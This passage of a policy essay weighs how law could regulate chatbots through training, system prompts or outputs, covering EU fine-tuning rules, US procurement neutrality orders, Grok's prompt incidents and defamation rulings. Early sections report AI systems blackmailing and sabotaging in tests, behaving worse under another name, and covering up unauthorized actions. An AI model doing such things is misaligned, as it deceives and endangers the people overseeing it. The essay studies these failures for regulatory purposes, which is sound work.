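Demonstrations of the right behaviour had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons made them far more effective. The advice data, using about a twenty-eighth as much text, worked as well as the largest set of examples, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. When the researchers left out Claude's rewriting of its advice to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

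Training on scenarios like those in the test could bring the test score close to zero without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. A law based on a measured result could fail in the same way. If the 1,000 pairs of political questions are public, a company can train on them and pass with a model that is still biased on other questions. The regulator would therefore have to keep the questions secret and replace them often. A rule that prescribes training examples would fix in law the method that did worst in the table. The most effective method relied on explanations that the company wrote and revised to suit its own statement of values, which would be difficult to prescribe in a statute.

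In one sabotage scenario from the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The newspaper's chatbot will presumably have its own name, so a test of the developer's version might overstate how well the newspaper's version behaves. This result comes from one scenario and an old model, but it is a good reason to test a product in the form people will use.

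Later evidence is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains an Anthropic research team's priorities and is not a controlled experiment, but it refers to real incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. The team now studies how training will affect later behaviour.

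Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to devise fine-tuning methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery, giving in to jailbreaks and, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), privacy violations. Each agent worked on one failure at a time and tried to improve scores on several public tests of it at once. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

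The effects of fine-tuning can generalize, at least when developers have several good measures of the failure and check the result on other measures. Such measures exist for privacy, but test designers would first have to agree on a definition of political neutrality.

### When someone else fine-tunes the model again

Suppose the developer has trained its model to be careful with criminal accusations, and the newspaper then fine-tunes it on 20 years of court reporting. The chatbot begins to confuse witnesses with defendants. The newspaper, not the developer, caused these errors, and it may not know that it did.

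The AI Act only partly covers fine-tuning. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but most chatbots are not high-risk, and the article has no rule on modifying general-purpose models. Recital 109 says only that when someone modifies such a model, the provider's duties should be limited to the modification. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, December 2025) concludes that some who modify a model must become providers themselves. Otherwise a company could take one of the most powerful models, fine-tune it on 4chan posts and release a chatbot that spreads hatred, and nobody would have a duty under the Act to assess the new risk.

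The European Commission chose a test based on computing power. Its AI Office proposed that a company should become a provider if its modification uses at least a third of the computation that went into the original model. The Commission kept the one-third figure as an indicative criterion in its July 2025 guidelines. For models that pose systemic risks, the AI Office proposed that a company should also become a provider if its modification takes the combined computation past 10²⁵ operations for the first time.

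Very few companies will ever use a third of a model's original training compute to modify it. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it would be about 10²³. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through 10,000 long sentences would take about 10¹⁸. The newspaper could do this almost 100,000 times without becoming a provider of the model.

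Hacker and Holweg accept that the threshold is clear and easy to apply, but argue that computation is a poor guide to risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and changes to a system prompt or to the documents a chatbot uses involve no training. They would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured review of who could be harmed and how. A company would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. In one of their examples, which is very close to the newspaper's, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports of accusations, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. They would treat the company as a provider however little computation it used, because a review would have identified the danger.

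This test follows the risk more closely, but it gives up much of the certainty that makes the threshold attractive, because a small business would have to decide for itself which changes are major. Treating the business as a provider would also do little for the councillor. For most general-purpose models, the provider's duties consist largely of documentation, a copyright policy and the public summary of training data, and none of these would correct a false statement. Hacker and Holweg propose an intermediate rule for future legislation. A company that makes a substantial change would assess its risks before release, while minor changes would need only an internal review and a written record.

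The councillor's remedy would come from national liability law, because the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, and damage to consumers' property or data, but not damage to reputation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied general liability rules to automated text in 2013, when it held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat chatbots similarly and to require each company to take the precautions that are reasonable given its control over the system.

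### Testing the model before and after

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance" to decide which company is responsible for a harmful output. The original developer would test its model and record the results. Whoever modifies the model would repeat those tests, examine any differences, and add tests for the intended use. If the harmful output appears only after the modification, the company that made the change would be responsible. If the original model produces it too, the developer would be responsible. If both contributed, the injured person could claim from either.

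If the original model makes false accusations in answer to 4 of 1,000 test questions about local people, and the newspaper's version does so for 40, the fine-tuning almost certainly caused the increase. An increase from 4 to 9 could easily be chance, so a court would need a larger test. The comparison is also little help in finding the cause of a single false sentence that neither model repeats when asked again.

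The method depends on access to the original model, which the developer may since have changed or withdrawn. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies. If a developer had not deposited a copy, the law would presume that its model was at fault until the developer proved otherwise, which it could do by showing evidence in confidence to a neutral third party. This presumption would require new legislation, but it would help claimants considerably, because under most national law the injured person must prove fault, and a councillor has no means of testing either model.

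Good test results for the original model should not always clear its developer of liability. A model can pass every test and still have safeguards that are easy to remove, and people do strip trained refusals out of released models. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against alterations it could have foreseen. A before-and-after comparison can show that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, but a court would still have to decide whether the developer should have made that change harder.

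## The case for regulating system prompts and published behaviour rules

System prompts state rules in ordinary sentences, and so do the documents in which some companies describe how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Fine-tuning turns a rule into small changes across billions of parameters, and nobody can read the rule back out of them. Deployer terms are also in plain language, but they are written for customers and users, not for the model.

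The main argument for regulating these texts is that the people they affect can read them and use them in court without an expert on neural networks. Suppose the newspaper's system prompt contains the line "Do not state that anyone has been convicted of a crime unless an article in the archive reports the conviction." The councillor's lawyer can show a judge that the chatbot's false answer about bribery departed from that instruction. If the line is missing, the lawyer can argue that a careful publisher would have included it.

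Readers can also follow changes in published prompts. Anthropic's public archive of prompts for its Claude chat service goes back to July 2024. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison loaded it into software that tracks revisions and described the changes in the prompts between two versions of Claude. xAI also has a public repository of prompts for its chatbot Grok, although Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab to publish such prompts.

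The other argument is that an operator can correct a bad instruction within hours, so a regulator's order could take effect the same day, without waiting for the next model.

### Executive Order 14319 and the budget office's memo

The main legal example is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only what the US federal government buys. Agencies may procure only language models that developers built according to two principles.

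"Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

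The exception for prompted judgments is easy to apply. An official who asks for a speech in favour of a carbon tax may receive a one-sided speech. The exception for visible judgments is more unusual because it treats publication as compliance. The order told the budget office to let vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. On a generous reading, a company could sell the government an opinionated model if users could see the instructions behind its opinions. However, the exception applies only to the ban on encoding judgments. The order also requires models to be neutral, with no such exception, and does not explain how this requirement fits with the exception for visible judgments.

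The guidance followed on 11 December 2025 as memo M-26-04. Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put both principles into new contracts for language models. The memo repeats the order's definition of neutrality but omits the words "such as DEI". It does not bind national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

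Every vendor must supply at least four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" describing the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. System prompts fall instead under the enhanced disclosures, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for them. The memo puts most emphasis on what the prompt tells the model to do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency may also ask which outputs the filters restrict, how the model scored on pairs of politically opposed questions, and what the company changed to comply with foreign law. A reseller may have to disclose any prompts, filters or fine-tuning it added.

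Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can. This protects trade secrets with little loss of oversight, since an official could not detect a political slant by reading a file of numbers.

To make the disclosures enforceable, agencies should make them material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. If the vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can then terminate the contract for default, and under the order the vendor pays for decommissioning the model.

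The memo does less for readers than the order seemed to promise. An agency can buy a chatbot without seeing its system prompt, and an agency that does see the prompt has no duty to publish it, so journalists and benefits claimants are no better off.

### How departments have applied the memo

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter dated 8 May, gives contracting officers a clause to insert in contracts. The clause is stricter in one important respect than the order, which forbids judgments that developers encode intentionally. The clause requires that default answers not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. A vendor could breach this unintentionally because of a slant in the training data.

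The clause is looser about prompts. On request, the vendor must provide "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour, so a summary might be enough. The vendor must also give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings. This list does not mention system prompts, which are the easiest to change.

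If the vendor breaks the clause, the department can set a deadline for fixing the problem. After that it can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance history or terminate the contract. For now the letter exempts management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories.

Other buyers have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, issued a clause in the autumn of 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency dropped a draft ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model for accuracy and objectivity, and the government may test it for "unsolicited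 ideological content". Three weeks later the Pentagon told its buyers that complying with the White House directives was mandatory, and gave them templates. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that buyers can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase. A company selling the same model to several departments may have to meet several definitions of neutrality.

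### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok, which answers users who tag it on the social network X, had several problems with its prompts in 2025. The failures in May and July help test how much readers can learn from prompts and how quickly a company can correct them.

The May failure began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the 14th. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. When one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to "white genocide", according to an AFP report in SpaceDaily's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025).

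The behaviour stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies, but the explanation took longer. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Meanwhile, outsiders had to infer the cause from the replies. According to Newsday, the computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck told reporters that someone must have "hard-coded" the answers, because they made nearly identical points and chatbot output normally varies.

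xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its review process. It promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. It did not reveal who had made the change or exactly how.

By July, the public could read Grok's prompt. PolitiFact reported that over the Independence Day weekend xAI added instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Days later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Reporters could immediately point to the new wording, which they could not have done in May.

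But xAI traced the problem to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to its statement reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update had brought back "deprecated instructions", which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then removed the old code and published a new prompt.

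Both incidents support the claim that instructions can be corrected quickly, though someone can also corrupt them within minutes. They support the claim about readability less well. If xAI's account of the July incident is right, readers could plausibly have blamed the published prompt, but the damaging instructions came from old code elsewhere in the system.

A published prompt may differ from the one in use even when nobody intends to deceive. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to publish everything their software adds to a conversation, with a dated record of each change. A government contractor that knowingly submitted a false prompt to get paid could also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Proving from outside the company which prompt is running is a harder technical problem.

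The Grok incidents also expose a weakness in M-26-04, which reserves termination for vendors that refuse to correct a violation. xAI corrected both failures within a day, so a similar vendor could fail repeatedly without ever refusing a correction. The budget office issued the memo five months after the second failure, and agencies need to amend older contracts only "to the extent practicable". In March, Hickok (2026) pointed out in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the government was expanding its use of Grok under an 18-month contract signed in September 2025. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral. Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them, and argues that someone without a stake in the result should do both.

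### Does the model do what the prompt says?

Even an accurate, complete system prompt governs only part of a model's behaviour. When the prompt conflicts with the model's training or a user's request, the model does not always follow it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *IHEval* (2025) with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. The system prompt agreed with later instructions in some examples and conflicted with them in others. Every model did much worse when the two conflicted, and the best open model followed the right instruction only 48 per cent of the time. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found similar failures in six models, even with conflicts over simple formatting. The models tended to follow certain kinds of instruction over others, whether they came from the operator or the user.

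Those models are now old, and developers train newer ones to give the system prompt priority. But how reliably a model must follow its instructions depends on the duty. A chatbot that follows an instruction to be even-handed 98 per cent of the time may be neutral enough for most purposes, but one that follows the newspaper's instruction about convictions at the same rate could still defame the councillor several times a week.

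A prompt can also have effects that a reader would not notice. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues gave six commercial models information about people from 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. Changing where the information appeared changed how the models described people and how they chose between groups in tests. A line telling the newspaper's chatbot that most of its readers are elderly might look harmless but still alter its answers. The researchers also point out that several companies may add instructions to one system without seeing each other's, so the prompt one company publishes may be only part of what the system receives. They want auditors to examine system prompts routinely.

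A system prompt does not always reveal important behaviour. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but belonged to xAI, so it searched for the company's or Musk's views. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", and anyone could see the change on GitHub. Reading the old prompt would not have revealed the problem, but editing it was still the quickest remedy. This is a reason to require tests of the model's answers as well as disclosure of its prompt, as the Energy Department does.

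### Who decides what is neutral

Even a clearly written neutrality rule gives officials some power over viewpoint. The order's definition of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns that models may leave out systemic racism and racial disparities unless users specifically ask about them. Suppose someone asks a government housing chatbot why few families in a neighbourhood own their homes. An accurate answer might have to mention that banks once refused mortgages to Black families there. Truth-seeking would favour including this history, but a vendor worried about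 its contract might think it safer to omit it.

Supporters can reply that the government is choosing a product for its own use, and that the order itself advises officials to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. Users can still ask for any perspective they like. These points narrow the objection, but a company might find it cheaper to sell everyone the version it built for the government. The First Amendment may also limit the conditions officials can attach to a contract.

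The GSA's change of wording is a better answer because it followed two rounds of public comment. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worries that "ideological content" could mean whatever officials want. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause leaves some room to pressure vendors, but less than before. These critics could quote and object to particular words because the government had put its rule in writing instead of informally pressuring a company's engineers.

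### Could a company's own rules become binding?

A legislature could avoid defining neutrality by holding each company to its own published standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company published voluntarily, is an obvious candidate.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company retired much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

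That may be good engineering. Anthropic's experiments also found that a model learned more from explanations than from examples of correct behaviour alone. But the approach makes the document harder to enforce. A court could decide whether a chatbot had broken a rule against volunteering an opinion on abortion, but it would struggle to decide whether the chatbot had shown enough care.

A published rule can already have legal effects. The US Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, and it could try the same approach with a promise about a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI would probably answer that the Model Spec is an aim rather than a guarantee. A government contract could turn that aim into an obligation by incorporating the text, and Executive Order 14319 already lists "specifications" among the documents that vendors may disclose. However,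 the GSA's clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The Digital Services Act offers a model for legislation. Article 14 requires online services to explain their content rules in clear language and to apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately, but lets each company decide what most of those rules are. A similar law for chatbots could require each company to state how it handles contested political questions and accusations against named people, record every change to these rules, and answer for serious or repeated departures from them.

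A law that punished broken promises without requiring any in particular would give companies good reason to promise as little as possible. The law would therefore have to specify which subjects a company's rules must cover and how precise they must be. Such a law would suit political neutrality best, because companies could adopt different standards and readers could choose between them. It would work much less well for the ban on sexual images made without consent, because no company should set its own standard for that.

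## The case for regulating outputs and leaving the method to the company

A law can also regulate only what a chatbot produces. The company could then change its data, training, prompts or filters as it saw fit, but would be responsible for the result. The law has usually treated speech this way. A newspaper that libels someone is responsible for the words it printed, and a court looks into its editing mainly to decide whether the newspaper was careless.

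Supporters of this approach also argue that harm occurs only at the output. If a model's parameters link a councillor's name to bribery, nobody suffers until the model writes the accusation and someone reads it. In most legal systems, the councillor could not sue over a reply that no one else had seen, because a defamatory statement has to reach a third person. Child abuse images in training data are an exception, since they wrong the child whatever the model later produces.

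A rule about results also remains usable when techniques change. When German courts ruled on AI-written falsehoods in 2025 and 2026, they relied mainly on two sections of a civil code that took effect in 1900. By contrast, China's standard still calls for keyword lists, an older technique.

### A duty to achieve a result and a duty to run a filter

A law about outputs can still prescribe a method. A legislature worried about the newspaper's chatbot might ban the harmful statement itself:

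> An operator shall not publish a false statement that a named person has been convicted of a crime.

Or it might require a precaution:

> An operator shall check every reply with software designed to detect false statements about named people and shall block any reply the software flags.

Under the ban, the newspaper could limit its answers about convictions to links to its archive, have a journalist check them, or decline to give them. If a false accusation got through, the newspaper would be liable however careful it had been. Under the software rule, the newspaper would comply once it installed a suitable classifier, even if the classifier missed the false statement about the councillor. It would also have to keep the classifier running after a redesign had made it unnecessary. Compliance with the software rule is easier to check, but the rule writes a particular technique into law, as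 a keyword list does.

No current method guarantees that a language model will never make a false statement about a person, so a strict ban would work partly as a fee the company pays for errors. That may be fair, since the company profits from the chatbot and the councillor does not. Many laws instead require only reasonable care, as the European image ban does for some systems, and a court or regulator decides later whether the company did enough.

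A strict duty of result suits labelling, because a company can reliably meet it, but not political neutrality, because no single reply can violate neutrality.

### What the Digital Services Act would require

The Digital Services Act mostly regulates outputs, but it was written for content that users post. Its hosting exemption, in Article 6, protects a company that stores information at a user's request from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. This makes sense for a social network, which cannot read everything before its users post it.

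The hosting exemption fits a chatbot's own words badly because the user did not provide them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that a model's outputs fall outside the definition of hosting. They cite earlier work by Hacker and colleagues, who pointed to a European Court of Justice ruling that a service can lose the exemption by giving up its neutral position, for instance by promoting users' content. A company whose model writes the text is even further from neutral.

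Some of what ChatGPT stores comes from users. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that prompts qualify as hosted information, and so do custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. If someone published a custom GPT whose instructions repeated the bribery story, OpenAI could be a host of those instructions and still be responsible for the replies as its own.

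Notice and action begins when someone reports illegal content to a host. The councillor would explain why the statement is illegal, say exactly where it is, give a name and email address, and confirm that the report is in good faith. The host must decide promptly and not arbitrarily, and tell the councillor the outcome. If the host can tell from the report, without detailed legal analysis, that the statement is illegal, it counts as knowing about it and can no longer rely on ignorance as a defence.

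A host that removes a user's post must give that user a statement of reasons, including the legal or contractual ground and whether software made the decision. Online platforms, which are hosts that also distribute users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small. Both the user and the person who complained have six months to appeal to the platform for free, and software alone may not decide the appeal. They can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

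This procedure is designed for illegal content that stays in one place. The false statement about the councillor may exist only in one reader's conversation, and the next reader may get it in different words, so deleting the original conversation would achieve almost nothing. The councillor needs the company to stop its chatbot from repeating the accusation, which is closer to what a court injunction requires.

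The Act's rules for the largest services are better suited to this. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must assess its systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' wellbeing. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the service must also do this before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The firm expects this to be demanding for AI companies because they change their models so often.

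The service must then reduce the risks through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, and an independent auditor checks its compliance each year. Article 35 lists possible measures, such as changing the service's design, terms, content moderation or algorithms, and prominently marking deepfakes. The company chooses among them, so the duty specifies the result and leaves the method open. But that result is lower risk across the whole service, which a company could achieve while its chatbot kept defaming one councillor.

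### The designation of ChatGPT

ChatGPT became the first generative AI service to fall under these stricter rules on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classed it as a "very large online search engine". The Commission lists it as having 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* notes that this is OpenAI's own figure, which the Commission published without endorsing OpenAI's calculation. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

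The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* reports that the Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web when it answers. But people also use ChatGPT to draft letters, talk through personal problems and ask questions that it answers without searching. The figure of 159.1 million covers only use of the search function.

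Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, follows a Politico report in reading the designation narrowly. On that reading, the rules should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think a broader reading is possible. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and they think ordinary chat could qualify as one. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision, whereas the designation of Snapchat covered social networking but not private messaging. OpenAI could also use the Snapchat comparison to argue that ordinary chat is its equivalent of private messaging.

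Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if ordinary chat is not a related system, OpenAI will have to examine how its model's design and training affect the information people receive. Their argument is strong where the same model writes both search and chat answers. If the model tends to confuse witnesses with defendants, an assessment of its search answers should reveal the problem, and correcting the model would improve its chat answers too. Such an assessment would more easily miss harms specific to long private conversations, such as emotional dependence. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University writes in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that it is an open question whether the Commission will apply the Act to the search features or to the whole service.

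Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries, so the narrow reading could leave out more than half of them. ChatGPT also determines automatically when to search, so two readers could ask the same question about the councillor and receive the same false answer, with only one of them covered by the Act's stricter rules. A company could reduce its duties by having its chatbot search less often, although readers would then have fewer sources to check.

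Stan sees a further advantage in the label "search engine", because calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its replies were other people's content and so deserved the hosting exemption. He overstates the effect of the "platform" label, since the exemption depends on who provided the particular information, but OpenAI would certainly have cited that label in court.

The Act may treat similar chatbots differently because of where companies put them. A Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. The newspaper's chatbot has far too few users for any of these extra duties to apply.

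Enforcement is also slow and expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation, reports that investigations under the Act typically take 18 to 24 months. It cites estimates that compliance costs one large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The councillor would get a faster and more personal remedy in court.

### How liability shapes a chatbot's design

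A company that expects to pay for harmful replies will redesign its system to avoid them, so the details of liability law affect engineering even when no statute mentions it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) examined this connection in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* under American law for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 falsely stated that a court had found Lemley, a law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The model may have done so because Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, so its training data need not have contained the accusation.

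In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Henderson and colleagues considered separately how Section 230 would apply to a basic pretrained model, a system that only quotes its sources, one that retrieves documents before answering, and one fine-tuned with human feedback. They found that both immunity and liability depend heavily on such technical details.

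A company whose system only quotes has the best argument that it is passing on someone else's words. If courts gave immunity to such systems but not to those that write summaries, companies would have a reason to build systems that only quote. That would prevent some invented accusations, but readers would lose useful explanations, and quotations taken out of context can also mislead. If liability depended on what a company knew, companies might do less red teaming, in which developers regularly test their models for harmful replies, because the results would later prove their knowledge in court.

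Henderson and colleagues oppose blanket immunity but warn against broad liability. They want courts to reward specific technical measures that make models safer and more trustworthy. This is sensible, but judges would have to understand a measure to reward it, so they would again be partly regulating methods.

### What courts have ordered

*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in May 2025, shows how a fault requirement can have the same effect. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit. Tedone (2026) recounts in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Riehl realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented, and Walters sued OpenAI.

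The court dismissed the claim on three independent grounds. First, it held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the reply as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it could not open the document and that the lawsuit was too recent for its training data. Second, Walters had not shown fault. Dori (2025), in *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI*, quotes the court's finding that Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not recover any other kind of damages.

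Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make false statements. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect a developer. A claimant in a similar case would therefore have to identify a precaution the company should have taken, perhaps in its training or filters. The councillor would find that difficult without access to OpenAI's systems.

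The ruling is weak evidence of how stronger claims would fare. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman calls the lawsuit terrible and draws only limited lessons from it. Goldman worries about judging care by industry practice, because OpenAI largely sets that practice and smaller companies may be unable to match it. Goldman adds that there would be little left to litigate if general warnings were enough to defeat a claim. The newspaper's reader would be a better witness than Riehl, because that reader had no special reason to distrust the chatbot.

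German courts have been more receptive, partly because claimants there asked for orders to stop false statements, which do not require proof of fault. In August 2025 Grok posted on X that Campact, a German campaigning association, received a large share of its funding from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money. LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court, issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, which had offered no evidence that the statement was true. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. It did not matter to the court that software had written the post. Grok described its answers as fact-based, so the court expected users to find them especially credible.

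The other German order concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google's search box had suggested adding the word for "scam" to a publisher's name, and the resulting overview began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and a related company to firms they had no connection with. One cited source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither of them.

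In May 2026 the regional court LG München I (2026) held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they drew conclusions that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not rely on the hosting exemption or insist on the notice procedure for ordinary search results. The court also rejected the argument that readers could check the links. A newspaper is responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and the court applied the same reasoning to a summary that readers can understand on its own.

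By the time of the ruling, Google was showing different text, which at one point warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court issued the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again. The court refused to ban two other statements. The publishers had not shown that one was false, and the other did not appear in the overviews.

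| Case | Order | Did the court prescribe a layer? |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, May 2025 | None, since the claim failed | No, though OpenAI's warnings and efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour |
| Campact against xAI, LG Hamburg, September 2025 | Not to repeat the claim about public funding, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach | No |
| Two publishing companies against Google, LG München I, May 2026 | Not to repeat eight claims about one company and seven about the other, with the same maximum fine | No, though the court observed that Google could compare its summaries with their sources |

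Both German orders are preliminary, and higher courts may disagree, but they give the councillor a promising legal argument. The newspaper presents the chatbot's replies on its own website, much as xAI presented Grok's on its own account, so a German court might well order the newspaper to stop repeating the accusation. The newspaper would then have to find a way to comply, even though it cannot retrain the model it licenses.

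### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, created a duty in the United States to remove sexual images made without consent. It also made it a crime to knowingly publish such images online or threaten to do so. The Act covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are images that were made or altered with AI or other software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones.

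Since May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' content have also had to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In the request, the person shown, or someone acting for that person, must identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties. The Act lets platforms choose their own detection tools and does not regulate how developers train image generators.

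The Act does little about private generation. If someone generates a sexual image of an adult neighbour and keeps it private, nobody has published anything. A website that only generates images for its users may not count as a platform under the Act, because it provides no forum for their content. Even if it did, the neighbour could not request removal without knowing the image exists. The duty to remove identical copies also does little against a generator that can make a slightly different picture each time.

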